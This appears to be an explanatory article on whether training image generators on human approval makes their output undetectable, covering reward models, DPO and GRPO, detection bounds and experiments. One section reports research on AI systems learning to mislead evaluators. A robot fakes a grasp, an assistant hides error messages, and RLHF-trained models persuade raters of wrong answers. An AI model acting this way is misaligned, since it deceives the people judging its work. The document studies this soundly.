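# Does training media generators on human approval make their fakes undetectable?

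## How media generators learn from human approval, and how fakes are detected

A media generator is a program that produces images, video or speech, usually from a written description called a prompt. Developers train it first on a large collection of existing material and then, increasingly, on people's reactions to its output. For example, raters compare many thousands of pairs of generated portraits and pick the more lifelike one in each pair, and the developer trains the generator to produce more of what they picked. Portraits with waxy skin or malformed hands tend to lose, so these flaws become rarer. If this continues for long enough, will people be unable to tell the generator's portraits from photographs? Will forensic software, which can measure things in a picture that no rater sees, also be unable to tell them apart?

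### How a latent diffusion model makes a picture

Most current image generators are latent diffusion models, which work on a compressed version of the picture instead of its pixels. An encoder compresses each training picture into a grid of numbers, called the latent code, and a decoder turns such codes back into pixels. The image model described in *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2025) compresses pictures eightfold along each side. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes a grid of 128 by 128 cells, and the decoder has to supply 64 pixels for every cell.

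The network that does the actual generating sits between encoder and decoder, and it learns by repairing damage. In the version that Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, use, the developer takes the code x₀ of a real picture and mixes it with random noise ε in some proportion t:

x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε

The network then learns to use the mixture and the prompt to estimate the direction from the picture to the noise (ε − x₀). Once it can do this at every noise level, it can generate a picture by running the process backwards. It starts from pure noise, removes a little of the noise at each of several dozen steps, and ends with a clean code, which the decoder turns into pixels.

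The training methods described next act on these denoising steps, not on the decoder. The LongCat team reused the decoder from another company's model, FLUX.1-dev. If a decoder leaves a statistical mark on every picture it produces, training on human approval can affect that mark only indirectly, by changing the codes the decoder receives.

### From votes to a trained generator

Training a generator to remove noise teaches it to produce pictures like those in its training data, which is not quite what users want. Preference tuning trains a finished generator further to produce more of what raters prefer, or of what a model of their preferences scores highly.

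Training on human approval begins with people's judgments of generated media. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, used about 5 million votes on more than 100 models from Arena, a website where visitors compare pictures from two models without knowing which model made which. The LongCat team worked on a smaller scale. It had annotators score six images per prompt from 1 to 5, discarded the images that scored 3, and paired the high-scoring images with the low-scoring ones.

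Votes are slow and training needs a great many of them, so developers usually fit a reward model, a program that gives each picture a single score r. The standard recipe, which *OneReward* (2025) sets out briefly, is the Bradley–Terry model. It ties the scores to the votes through

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If two portraits have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 50%. If A leads by one point, the chance is 73%, and if it leads by two, 88%. Fitting means adjusting the scores to make the votes people cast as probable as possible. Some developers fit absolute ratings instead. Xu and colleagues tried both and got better-looking pictures with a reward model that predicts a rating from 1 to 5.

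Two methods dominate the last step, in which the generator itself changes. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a reward model and uses the pairs directly. It compares the generator in training with a frozen copy of the original, and minimizes

loss = −log σ( β·[ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] )

Here w is the winning picture and l the losing one, π is the probability that the generator in training gives a picture, π₀ is the probability that the frozen copy gives it, and β controls how close the generator stays to the frozen copy. The loss falls when the winner gains probability relative to the loser. Computing the exact probability of a finished picture is impractical with a diffusion model, so developers use the denoising error instead. Restoring a noised winner more accurately than the frozen copy does counts as a gain for the winner.

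Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) does need a score. For each prompt the generator makes a group of pictures, the reward model scores them all, and each picture's advantage is its distance from the group average in standard deviations:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

If four portraits score 2, 4, 6 and 8, their advantages are about −1.3, −0.4, +0.4 and +1.3. The update makes the denoising steps that led to the better two more probable and the others less so, with a cap on how far any one update can go. Many current models use a deterministic sampler, so developers add randomness to the denoising steps during training. Otherwise the images in a group would vary too little to compare (Liu, He and Li, 2026, *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*).

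DPO in this form learns from a fixed set of comparisons. GRPO scores pictures the generator has just made, so training can push the generator well beyond anything the raters saw. It also amplifies the reward model's mistakes. Ban and colleagues found that the score kept rising after the pictures began to get worse.

### How common preference tuning is

Training on human approval is close to universal among image generators whose makers publish their methods. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten technical reports on leading systems, released between April 2025 and April 2026. All ten systems went through a final stage of reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards instead of examples to imitate. This stage now usually combines DPO and GRPO, and it is short. The LongCat team ran 1.4 million steps of initial training, then 4,000 steps of DPO and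 300 of GRPO, although the number of pictures per step also differs between stages.

Research has grown accordingly. Liang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models*, counted 13 papers on the subject from 2019 and 2020 combined, and 91 from January 2024 through July 2025. Liu and colleagues put the number of papers since GRPO was first used on image generators, in mid-2025, at more than 200, including some on video and speech. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, call the present an era of "RL-based Post-training".

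This count of research papers is weaker evidence for video and speech than for images, because it does not show what companies do to their products. The biggest gap in the evidence is about the leading products. Wu and colleagues note that Google and OpenAI publish almost nothing about how they build their image generators, Nano Banana and GPT-Image-2.

### Liking, matching and looking real

"Human approval" covers at least three different questions, and only one of them is about fakery.

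A developer may ask people which picture they like better, whatever their reasons. A reward model trained on the answers provides a general preference reward. The Arena votes record this kind of preference, and PickScore and HPS, two public reward models that researchers often use, predict it.

Developers may also have raters judge whether a picture matches its prompt. For the model in *Z-Image* (2025), raters clicked on each element of the prompt that the picture did not match, and the score was the share of elements it did match. An obvious cartoon can get a perfect score because this test doesn't measure realism.

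The developer can also ask whether the picture looks like a real recording, which gives a realism reward. People can answer that question, as in the opening case, or real photographs can provide the training signal. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (2026) uses real images in place of hand-labelled preference pairs. The remaining option is a detector reward, which comes from a program that detects generated media. The LongCat team used one alongside other rewards. In *RealGen* (2025), one component of the reward is 1 minus the probability a detector assigns to the picture being fake.

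*PortraitGen* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the published system closest to the opening case. The team collected about 10,000 real portraits and had three generators each make a counterpart from each portrait's caption, which yielded 30,000 pairs. They then trained a vision-language model to pick the more artificial-looking picture in each pair. On 1,000 test pairs it was right 96% of the time, while the same model without this training scored 51%, about chance. The labels came from each picture's known origin rather than from human raters, so the reward model could learn from any difference between photographs and generated portraits, including differences too faint for a person to see. Raters' votes carry information about those faint differences only by accident. In practice, PortraitGen's reward is much closer to a detector reward than to one based on human votes.

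What people like in an image overlaps somewhat with what makes it look real. Ban and colleagues saw their generator, trained on general preference, drift towards photographic looks even when the prompt asked for a storybook illustration. But in one case shown by Li and colleagues, several general preference rewards scored a generated portrait with badly distorted hands above the real photograph beside it. A picture can also be popular partly because it is glossier than any photograph. Li and colleagues complain that the usual tuning produces over-saturated colours, and Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* describes oversaturated textures as a known issue in the field and aims to avoid them.

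Many developers combine the questions in one reward, so a reward's name is a poor guide to what it selects for. The *Z-Image* reward model scores prompt-following, aesthetic quality and how AI-generated the picture seems, and GRPO then trains the generator on the combined score. Xu and colleagues had annotators rate "fidelity", which covers unnatural smoothing and repeated textures, as part of the data for what they call an aesthetic reward.

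### Ways of telling a fake

The oldest way to detect a fake is to look or listen for visible flaws, which are signs of generation that an attentive person can see or hear. A forensic detector is a program that estimates from the file alone whether a generator made it. It can use both visible flaws and hidden traces, which are statistical signs that software can measure but people do not perceive.

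Watermarks and provenance labels depend on the maker's cooperation. A watermark is a signal that the maker adds to the media so that someone can check its origin later. A provenance label is signed metadata, attached to the file, that records how the maker produced it. Neither depends on flaws in the media, so a generator's output could in principle be perfectly lifelike and still carry both.

Claims about detection rest on a few measures, and a small example shows how they differ. A detector scores eight images from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning "more likely generated". The four generated pictures score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the four photographs score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

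- *Accuracy* is the share of correct verdicts. If the operator calls everything above 0.5 generated, the detector catches three of the four fakes and clears three of the four photographs, which makes 75%. Guessing would give 50%, but only because half the files are fake. Where one file in a hundred is fake, calling everything real gives 99%.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of real items that the detector wrongly calls generated, here one in four, or 25%. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.75, the detector flags no photographs but catches only two fakes. Accuracy is still 75%, and the false-positive rate is now zero.
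- *AUROC* is the chance that the detector scores a random generated item above a random real one. Of the 16 possible pairs of a fake and a photograph, the fake has the higher score in 13, so the AUROC is 81%, whatever the threshold. Guessing gives 50%.

For anyone screening large numbers of mostly real pictures, the false-positive rate matters most: 1% of a million photographs is 10,000 false accusations.

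Researchers often report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of real items cleared, because guessing scores 50% on it whatever the mix of real and fake files. In a comparison of detectors on images from 17 mostly older generators, *Beyond Artifacts* (2025) reports an average of 50.3% for one detector, SAFE, and 85.0% for another, FatFormer, so a claim that fakes are undetectable needs to specify the detector. A third detector, UnivFD, reached only 72.5% in balanced accuracy but 86.8% in average precision, which, like AUROC, depends only on how the detector ranks the files. UnivFD ranked the images better than its balanced accuracy suggests, and a badly placed threshold for labeling images fake probably explains much of the difference.

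### Two versions of the claim

The worry about approval training comes in a strong and a weak version, which are easy to run together.

The strong version of the claim is that training on approval amounts to training for undetectability. On this view, anything that gives a picture away is a defect, raters mark down defects, and enough training removes them all. People and forensic detectors should then both perform near chance at telling fakes from real pictures.

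The weak version of the claim is that training on human approval removes only the flaws raters notice, because only those lower a generator's ratings. Traces that raters can't see would remain, so software could still detect fakes after people no longer can.

The strong and weak versions predict different results from the same experiment. One generator is given the same prompts before and after preference tuning, and its output is shown to people and to a held-out detector, which is one that wasn't used in the training. If the strong version is right, human accuracy and the detector's AUROC should fall together. If the weak version is right, human accuracy should fall while the AUROC stays roughly the same, and the AUROC might even rise if the tuning adds gloss that photographs lack. The detector has to be held out because a generator trained on a particular detector's score will naturally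 do well against that detector.

The kind of reward matters as much as the amount of training. The strong version of the claim is most plausible where the reward comes from a detector or, as in PortraitGen, from the known origin of each picture, because such a reward can penalize hidden traces directly. With ordinary votes, a hidden trace can affect training only if it tends to occur with something raters see.

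## What theory predicts when raters cannot see every trace

Under idealized conditions, it can be proved that training leads to undetectable fakes if the reward responds to every difference between generated and real pictures, but leaves hidden traces in place if the reward responds only to what raters see. The proofs are short, but it is harder to establish how closely real training resembles these conditions.

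### What reward training aims at

Developers usually restrain a generator while it learns to raise its score, because otherwise it may drift into strange pictures that the reward model happens to like. The standard restraint is a penalty for leaving the original model. Training then looks for the distribution of pictures p that maximizes

E_p[r(x)] − β·KL(p ‖ p_gen)

The first term is the average reward. In the second, p_gen is the original generator, β is the weight of the penalty, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p(x)/p_gen(x)) over the pictures that p produces. It is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The solution is

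p_new(x) = p_gen(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this back turns the objective into β·log Z − β·KL(p ‖ p_new). Only the second part depends on p, and it is best when p equals p_new.

So training multiplies the probability of each picture by a factor that depends on its score. With β = 1, an extra point of reward makes a picture about 2.7 times as probable relative to the others, and with β = 0.5 about 7.4 times. Physicists call the result the Boltzmann distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through control theory to the tuning of language models, where researchers largely rediscovered it. Rafailov and colleagues used it in 2023 to derive DPO, so in the ideal case DPO and penalized reinforcement learning have the same target. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*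 (Korbak and colleagues, 2022) interprets the formula as an update of beliefs, with the original generator as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence.

One particular reward makes the strong version true. In *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) set r(x) = log(p_real(x)/p_gen(x)), where p_real is the distribution of real pictures. With β = 1, the formula gives p_gen·(p_real/p_gen), which equals p_real. The generator would then produce every kind of picture as often as it occurs in reality, so no detector could beat guessing. An ideal detector trained on equal numbers of real and generated pictures can supply this reward. If it assigns probability D(x) to x being real, then D(x)/(1 − D(x)) equals p_real(x)/p_gen(x), and the log of that ratio is r(x).

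Other methods also push the generator toward matching the real data. In *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) build the detector from the generator's own probabilities and prove that, with unlimited model capacity, the best possible generator matches the real data. The method in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) treats real images as preferred to the generator's own, and stops updating the generator only when the two distributions match.

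Ordinary raters can't supply such a reward, because they see only part of what is in the file. Split each picture into v, everything a rater can see, and h, everything else. If the reward depends only on v, the formula becomes

p_new(v, h) = [p_gen(v)·exp(r(v)/β) / Z]·p_gen(h | v)

Training changes only the bracketed term, which is how often pictures with a given appearance turn up. Among pictures that look the same, hidden traces are as common as before. This holds for any β and any reward on v, including one that reflects only raters' taste. If r(v) is the log ratio for the visible features and β = 1, the distribution of those features comes to match that of real pictures, but the frequency of hidden traces at each appearance doesn't change.

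Beltran-Velez and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. Their reward is computed only from the features that a pretrained image network φ extracts, and the ideal result is the smallest change to the generator that makes those features match the features of real pictures. They restricted the reward partly because a detector with full access might separate real from generated pictures by artifacts that don't affect quality. A method designed to improve quality may therefore, by design, leave in place the artifacts that a forensic analyst would want to keep.

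### An example with one flaw and one trace

Suppose 5% of real photographs have a visible flaw, such as an oddly smooth face, and 2% contain a hidden trace. Of generated pictures, 45% have the flaw and 95% have the trace. Within each group, the flaw and the trace occur independently. The test set has equal numbers of real and generated pictures.

A viewer who labels every flawed picture as generated catches 45% of the fakes and correctly identifies 95% of the photographs, for an accuracy of 70%. A detector that uses the trace catches 95% of the fakes and correctly identifies 98% of the photographs, for an accuracy of 96.5%.

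Now the developer trains the generator on an ideal reward for visible realism, with β = 1. A flawed picture scores log(0.05/0.45), or −2.20, and a clean one scores log(0.95/0.55), or +0.55. The formula multiplies the share of flawed pictures by 0.05/0.45 and the share of clean ones by 0.95/0.55, so the new shares are 5% and 95%, the same as among real pictures. The viewer's accuracy drops to 50%. The trace is still in 95% of both flawed and clean pictures, so the detector's accuracy stays at 96.5%.

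In principle, this reward could come from the votes of raters who see a photograph beside a generated picture and choose which is real. If one picture is flawed and the other clean, the Bradley–Terry formula, with the log ratios as scores, gives a chance of σ(0.55 + 2.20), about 94%, that the clean one is the photograph. If votes split in that proportion, a reward model fitted to them recovers the ideal reward. If raters agree more often than the evidence warrants, the fitted model puts a larger reward gap between clean and flawed pictures. If they picked the clean picture 99% of the time, the same training would cut the flaw rate to 0.8%, well below the rate in photographs.

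Independence is a convenient assumption that may well be false. A generator that renders hair badly might get both the visible strands and the pixel statistics wrong in the same pictures. If the trace is in every flawed picture and 60% of the clean ones, it appears in 78% of generated pictures before training and 62% afterwards, because training has replaced many flawed pictures with clean ones. The detector falls from 88% to 80%. Removing every flaw would only take it to 79%, since 60% of clean pictures still carry the trace.

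Visible flaws and the traces raters cannot see can also be negatively correlated. Heavy smoothing, for example, might hide a botched face but leave unnatural statistics behind, so that clean pictures carry the trace more often than flawed ones. In that case, training on visible realism makes fakes easier to detect.

| Where generated pictures carry the trace | Detector before training | Detector after training |
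|---|---|---|
| 95% of flawed and 95% of clean | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| all flawed, 60% of clean | 88% | 80% |
| 60% of flawed, all clean | 90% | 98% |

The viewer's accuracy falls from 70% to 50% in all three cases, so a fall in human accuracy does not show what has happened to the detector's accuracy.

### Too much reward, and the wrong kind

Matching reality exactly requires the right penalty as well as the right reward. With β = 0.5, the formula squares the ratio, and the flaw rate in the example falls to 0.3%, against 5% in photographs. Zheng and colleagues prove more generally that, in their method, a β below 1 can make the generator "overshoot" the real data. A β of 2 undershoots, leaving 17% of the pictures flawed. Overshooting gives viewers a new but weak clue. A viewer who called every clean picture generated and every flawed one real would be right 52% of the time. Someone who saw hundreds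 of pictures from one source might find it suspicious that hardly any had a flaw.

General preference rewards can push the visible features of generated pictures away from reality. Suppose 20% of photographs and 50% of generated pictures are glossy, and raters prefer a glossy picture to a matte one four times out of five. With β = 1, training raises the glossy share of generated pictures to 80%. The accuracy of a viewer who judges by gloss alone then rises from 65% to 80%. Beltran-Velez and colleagues criticize rewards learned from preferences for the same reason.

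### The limit on any detector

A formula also gives the best accuracy any detector can reach. Suppose the detector flags every picture in some set A, and that half of the test pictures are generated. Then

accuracy = ½ + ½·[P_gen(A) − P_real(A)]

The bracket's largest value over all possible sets A is the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of the two kinds of picture. TV ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they never overlap. The best possible accuracy is therefore ½ + ½·TV. *What makes an image realistic?* (Theis, 2024) describes this as the success rate of an optimal observer who has seen unlimited examples of both kinds.

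The distance depends on what the observer receives. In the first example, where flaws and traces are independent, it is 0.93 for an observer who can measure both and 0.40 for one who sees only flaws. In *Rethinking Visual Provenance*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore insist that any claim about detection specify what the verifier receives. A screenshot or compressed copy may carry less information than the original file, and processing real and generated pictures in the same way can never increase the distance between them.

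TV also limits the other measures of detection. The share of fakes caught can exceed the false-positive rate by at most TV. After training in the second row of the table, TV is 0.60, so a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% can catch no more than 61% of the fakes. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derive a bound on AUROC as well:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

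With a TV of 0.60 that is 92%, and with 0.20 it is 68%.

### What the impossibility arguments establish

Several writers have concluded from these bounds that detection will eventually fail. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) calls the detection of AI-generated text a "transient phenomenon" that works only until models come close enough to human writing. In *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025) prove that in the limiting case, where the generator's distribution equals that of real images, no detector does better than always guessing the more common class.

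The proof is sound, but its premise is disputed. Aczel and colleagues also point out that some detector beats guessing whenever the two distributions differ. In their own experiments, with small diffusion models and 32-by-32-pixel images, a detector with all its layers retrained came close to perfect accuracy on most of 19 datasets. On the one dataset they tested at several resolutions, detection became easier as resolution rose.

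Sadasivan and colleagues assume that TV falls as models become more advanced, and they acknowledge that measuring TV from a finite sample is extremely hard. Their evidence comes from artificial sequences of three tokens and from four sizes of GPT-2, a language model released in 2019. To make the GPT-2 estimate feasible, they sorted the whole vocabulary into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. Merging categories can hide differences but not create them, so the distance between the full texts could still be large even if the distance between the group sequences shrinks. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) disputes the premise, arguing that a gap between real and generated content remains.

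Even a small gap is useful to someone with many samples. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) shows that the distance between the two possible sources of a set of independent samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as the set grows. For example, a TV of 0.1 limits accuracy on a single picture to 55%. But if an account posts 400 independent pictures, all real or all generated, a majority vote over the verdicts of a detector with that accuracy is right about 98% of the time, provided the detector errs equally often in both directions. This helps a platform investigating an account, but not a newspaper with one photograph.

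A detector's failure also does not prove that fakes are undetectable, because a better detector may exist. Garland (2026) explains in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* that a detector with accuracy a shows that TV is at least 2a − 1, so an accuracy of 50% shows only that TV is at least zero. Garland adds that real material comes from many different sources, which the simple bounds leave out. If a tenth of students write within a TV distance of 0.05 of AI text, a detector that catches 80% of AI text must wrongly flag at least 7.5% of honest work on average. The same arithmetic would apply to photographs if some phones process their pictures until they resemble generated ones.

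The bounds do not limit detection when a generator's maker has watermarked its output. Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024), in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, use a secret key to choose the starting noise of a diffusion model. Without the key, no efficient program can tell marked pictures from unmarked ones, so the watermark does not measurably reduce quality, but anyone with the key can detect it. Sadasivan and colleagues also note that a watermark can keep TV high. The impossibility arguments therefore apply to unmarked media, and only to the extent that generated media converge on real media.

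### Why realism is hard to score

The ideal reward requires p_real, which nobody can write down. Theis examines the obvious substitutes and finds that they fail even for coin tosses.

One substitute is to score a picture by how probable it is. But if a coin lands heads very slightly more often than tails, the single most probable sequence of a thousand tosses is a thousand heads, which anyone would take for a malfunction. A second substitute is typicality, which requires only that a sequence be about as probable as sequences from that source usually are. For a perfectly fair coin, all sequences of a given length are equally probable, so a thousand heads is as typical as any other result. Theis's objection is that both scores are calculated on the assumption that the picture came from the real source, which is what they are supposed to help determine.

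A workable score has to compare explanations. Theis proposes what he calls a universal critic:

U(x) = −log P(x) − K(x)

P(x) is the probability that the real source produces the picture x, and K(x) is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A high U means that the picture looks unrealistic. A run of a thousand heads in coin flips scores high because a very short program can produce it, so a simple process explains it better than chance does. Given enough examples, the universal critic is as sensitive as any other test based on a computable alternative. No program can compute K exactly, so developers can only approximate it.

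Theis's account explains two problems with the rewards developers use. First, a score that works well on existing pictures can fail when a generator is trained to maximize it, because training steers the generator toward unrealistic pictures that the score's designer did not anticipate. Second, a score that rates each picture separately cannot detect repetition. A generator that always returned the same excellent portrait would score well every time, while a human rater would notice after a few copies. Human raters fall between such a score and an ideal observer with unlimited examples, because they can compare pictures but see only a limited number.

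Human viewers are also weaker critics than the universal critic, which detects unrealistic properties that they would miss. *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (2025) applies this idea to image compression and concludes that output good enough for such a critic is good enough for any weaker one, "such as a human observer". But human approval of a picture is little evidence that it would satisfy a stronger critic.

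### Approval and what raters cannot check

Early research on learning from human feedback showed that a system can learn to appear to do a task without doing it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a system, built with DeepMind, that learned tasks from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. One simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hold its hand in the camera's line of sight to the object, which looked like a grasp to the evaluators. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the evaluators judge depth.

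Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a theory of such cases. In their model, the human evaluator sees only part of what happened and forms a belief about the rest. Standard training then maximizes how good the outcome looks to the evaluator. They prove that if this produces worse behaviour than maximizing the true goal would, the system must be making people overrate its results, sacrificing real performance to make a better impression, or both. In one example, a software assistant learns to hide the error messages from failed installations, because an evaluator who finds nothing about an installation in the log thinks the assistant probably never attempted it, and judges that less harshly than a failure. The result extends to DPO.

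Lang and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the training algorithm accounts for what the evaluator can see. It led to the best behaviour in three of four toy cases. It can't work in general, because when two outcomes look identical to the evaluator, no number of votes can show which is better. Votes on generated portraits likewise can't show differences in traces that raters can't see.

In these examples, training teaches the assistant to hide its errors because it is rewarded for doing so, but a trace that no rater notices doesn't affect a media generator's reward. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect a generator trained on ordinary approval to learn to evade forensic software. Any evasion that occurs would be a side effect of removing visible flaws.

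In experiments reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) found that language models trained on human approval learned to persuade evaluators of wrong answers. For comparison, they trained models on a perfect reward, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, the explanations were often unconvincing, and evaluators said they were unsure. Raters might likewise prefer glossier images to those from a generator trained to match photographs perfectly.

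The white lines of 2017 helped raters see more, whereas later work on image generators changes where the reward comes from. The methods of Zheng and colleagues and of Beltran-Velez and colleagues take it from real pictures, and PortraitGen takes it from each picture's known origin. In the formula, v then stands for whatever the reward network can detect rather than what a rater sees.

### What experiments have to test

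Hidden traces are predicted to survive only if, first, the reward does not respond to them. Reward models are neural networks that take pixels as input, even when they are trained on human votes. If the losing pictures tended to contain a faint trace, the network may have learned to penalize the trace itself, and what raters can see would not tell us what the reward detects.

The formula also describes an ideal end point that real training may not reach. Real runs are short. A generator also uses one set of weights for every picture, so a change that improves skin could alter pixel statistics everywhere, including in pictures that look the same as before. For diffusion models, according to Beltran-Velez and colleagues, the formula is guaranteed to hold for finished pictures only if training adds noise on a particular "memoryless" schedule.

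Reweighting cannot make the generator produce pictures that the original could never produce, which counts against the strong version of the claim. The formula multiplies probabilities, so a probability of zero stays zero. If the decoder, which tuning leaves unchanged, marks every picture whatever the code, even a perfect detector reward cannot make unmarked pictures more likely. Only measuring each decoder can show whether some codes decode without the mark.

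We also don't know in advance how flaws and traces are related, which depends partly on whether people and detectors rely on different cues. The table shows that detection can become harder or easier depending on this relationship.

Finally, the accuracies in the example are for a detector fitted to the tuned generator. A detector fitted to the original model may fail after tuning because the trace has changed form, even though a new detector would find it easily. An experiment that tests only the old detector can't distinguish a trace that has vanished from one that has changed form. The before-and-after comparison therefore needs both the old detector and one retrained on the new output.

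## Experiments that train image generators on different rewards

Training on general preference makes pictures more attractive, but it often makes a capable generator's pictures look less like photographs. Rewards aimed at realism do much better with viewers. Few of these experiments also tested the pictures with forensic software, but *RealGen*, the main exception, did. In its tests, general preference rewards slightly lowered the estimated likelihood that the pictures were real, as judged by a detector not used in training, while a reward taken from other detectors more than doubled it.

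### General preference and its side effects

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hong, Kao and colleagues tuned separate versions of Janus-Pro, an open generator that builds a picture piece by piece instead of denoising it, each on a different reward. The rewards included HPS, an object detector that checks whether the picture contains the objects in the prompt, and a vision-language model that judges whether picture and prompt match. Each version improved on its own reward and got worse on others. The version trained on HPS began producing vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, and its scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200 of about 3,000. The two prompt-matching rewards led to simpler scenes centred on the requested objects. Every version also produced malformed pictures, with warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human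 body merged into a bear's head.

Reward models trained on people's votes can fail to penalize flaws that people would object to, such as a third arm. Hong and colleagues tested this with 202 pairs of generated pictures, one clean and one malformed, made from the same prompt. HPS gave the clean picture the higher score in 53% of the pairs, which is no better than guessing in a sample of this size. A predictor of aesthetic quality did so in only 42%, so it scored the malformed picture higher more often than the clean one. ImageReward, another model of general preference, was the best of the existing rewards at 68%. Training on approval therefore may not remove every flaw that raters would notice, because the generator learns from the reward model, and a flaw can survive if the reward model doesn't detect it.

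Their remedy, ArtifactReward, uses an existing vision-language model to judge whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is the probability that the model answers "no" relative to "yes". The model stays unchanged, but an automatic procedure rewrites the question over several rounds, using about 200 labelled pictures, until the answers separate clean pictures from malformed ones. ArtifactReward gave the clean picture the higher score in 80% of the pairs.

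Hong and colleagues then added it to the other rewards and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, score the results for realism and for aesthetics. They used two sizes of Janus-Pro, with about 1 billion and 7 billion adjustable weights.

| Training | Realism, small model | Aesthetics, small model | Realism, large model | Aesthetics, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
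| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Training on HPS made both models' pictures more attractive, but it made only the small model's pictures more realistic. The small model's pictures probably had so many obvious faults that training on almost any quality reward would have made them more realistic. The large model had less room to improve and probably learned mostly the style that HPS scores highly. Adding ArtifactReward made both models' pictures more realistic but reduced the gain in attractiveness. An AI judge gave these scores, and it may miss some of the same flaws as the vision-language model behind ArtifactReward.

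Diffusion models drift too. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tuned FLUX.1-dev, the open model used in most of the experiments below. Training on HPSv2 made its pictures oversaturated. Training on UnifiedReward, a reward model that scores both quality and fit to the prompt, made them unnaturally dark, and the score kept rising as they darkened.

Wang and colleagues blame the way GRPO calculates advantages. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group, so four portraits that score 3.01, 3.02, 3.03 and 3.04 get the same advantages as four that score 2, 4, 6 and 8. A gap of a hundredth of a point, which may reflect only the reward model's bias toward dark pictures, therefore affects the generator's training as much as a gap of two points.

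Wang and colleagues' own method compares every pair of pictures in the group and uses each picture's win rate as its reward. The tuned generator kept FLUX.1-dev's original look and followed prompts better. Win rates alone cannot explain these results, because if the comparisons put four portraits in a clear order, the win rates are 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, and the advantages come out the same as before. The comparisons must also be more reliable than the scores were. Wang and colleagues made them with a different version of UnifiedReward that reasons before it answers.

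Human raters have also found pictures less realistic after preference training. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, tuned FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 with four training methods. Five trained annotators then rated the pictures for each of 500 prompts. They rated 8.2% of the original model's pictures excellent for realism, compared with 5.3% to 5.9% after three of the methods and 8.3% after the fourth. One of the methods, DanceGRPO, often made pictures too glossy, with hard bright edges.

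Part of the reason is that the reward models are themselves biased. Shen and colleagues report that HPSv2 favours reddish tones, PickScore purple ones and ImageReward overexposed areas, and that such models tend to give higher scores to smooth pictures with little detail. They also cite an agreement rate of only 59.7% between annotators on the HPSv2 data, which gives a reward model a weak signal to learn from.

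*The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trade-off in another model, Stable Diffusion 3. After the model was trained on PickScore, twelve expert evaluators preferred its pictures aesthetically but rated them lower for quality, a category that includes artifacts and distortions.

The drift can also go the other way. Ban and colleagues' generator became too photographic, so they added a penalty to hold it back. A judge model compares each new picture with one that the untuned generator made from the same prompt, because excessive photorealism is hard to recognize in a single picture. They also had to penalize garbled text that nobody had requested. Training on general preference can therefore make pictures more or less realistic, depending on the reward model and probably also on the generator.

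### Asking a preference model for realism

Shen and colleagues got far better results from the same reward model by changing what they asked of it. HPS scores how well a picture goes with a text. Their method, SRPO, scores each picture twice, once with words for the wanted look added to the prompt and once with words for an unwanted look. In its simplest form the reward is the difference:

r(x) = HPS(x, prompt + "realistic") − HPS(x, prompt + unwanted look)

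If HPS rates red pictures higher, a red picture gains on both scores and most of the advantage cancels. This leaves the part of the score that depends on the picture looking realistic.

With this reward, annotators rated 38.9% of the pictures excellent for realism, against 8.2% for the original model. The subtraction seems to account for nearly all of the gain, because the same training technique with the ordinary HPS score reached only 5.9%. The HPS score stayed at 0.289 after training. DanceGRPO raised it to 0.297 while the share of excellent pictures fell to 5.3%, so a developer who relied on HPS would have chosen the less realistic generator.

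This improvement in realism required no detector or photographs. HPS builds on CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and had evidently learned something about what a realistic picture looks like. Untuned CLIP also worked as a reward, though less well. Realism improved further when Shen and colleagues replaced the generated training pictures with photographs, but they show this only in examples.

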